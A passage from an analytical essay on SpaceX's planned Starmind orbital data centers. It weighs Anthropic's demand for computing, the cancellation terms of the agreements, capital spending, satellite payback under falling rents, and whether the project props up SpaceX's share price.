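In November Musk said that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts (Seyfferth 2026, *Musk*). SpaceX plans to add that amount on the ground next year, and Starmind is unlikely to provide as much before the 2030s. The remark is good evidence of strong demand for computing, but only weak evidence that anyone wants it in orbit. A signed order for orbital capacity, with a price and a delivery date, would be much better evidence of orbital demand.

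The Anthropic agreements would also be a poor basis for financing satellites, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the first opportunities to give notice in January and March 2027. That is a tolerable risk for a ground data center that pays for itself within a year. An AI1 launched at $200 per kilogram costs $6.5 million before interest. If rents fell by a fifth each year, the satellite would take almost two years to earn that back at a starting rent of $40 per watt, and would never earn it back at a starting rent of $20.

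SpaceX has told shareholders little about what it spends on Starmind. In August Musk said launches would begin in 2027, and the company repeated that date in October. SpaceX spent $18.4 billion on capital projects in the second quarter, including $15.8 billion on AI computing. The remaining $2.6 billion had to cover Starship, launch sites, satellite production and ground stations. Unless SpaceX counts some Starmind spending under AI computing, the project received less than a seventh of the total, and probably much less.

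### The plan and the share price

Critics think Starmind matters more to SpaceX's share price than to its computing business. The timing gives them some support, since Musk presented AI1 days before the share sale. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* notes that SpaceX's listing documents said most of its value would come from AI. APNIC's *The economics of SpaceX* (2026) calls the valuation, then about $2.16 trillion, a classic bubble that rests on a "hazy vision" of the company's future. The essay is about Starlink, X and Grok and doesn't discuss orbital data centers, but the same objection applies to a plan for a million satellites that have yet to fly.

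By early August, SpaceX's shares had fallen by roughly half from their June peak. Fortune (2026) reported that investors worried Musk had oversold the company's future and was spending too much.

Supporters can now point to SpaceX's third-quarter profit of $4.4 billion and to its AI revenue, which nearly tripled in three months. The shares also recovered some of their losses. Musk plans to give one share to each of America's 72 million children. Gerut values the plan at $10.5 billion, which implies a share price of about $146 in October. At that price, the company is worth around $2 trillion, still more than 100 times its annualized third-quarter profit.

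Investors are paying for growth, but they can expect a lot of it without Starmind. Musk predicts revenue of $1 trillion in 2030. At his figure of $30 to $50 in annual revenue per watt, SpaceX could earn that from 20 to 33 gigawatts of computing, and it expects to have about 13 gigawatts on the ground by the end of 2027. Rents may well fall as capacity comes online, so the target is ambitious. But it doesn't depend on satellites, which weakens the claims that Starmind supports the share price and that SpaceX needs Starmind to keep growing.

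A pilot of 100 satellites would cost about $1 billion, less than 3% of what SpaceX expects to spend this quarter. SpaceX could easily afford that whether it wanted to impress investors or to find out if the satellites work, so the small sums involved so far don't show which motive it has.
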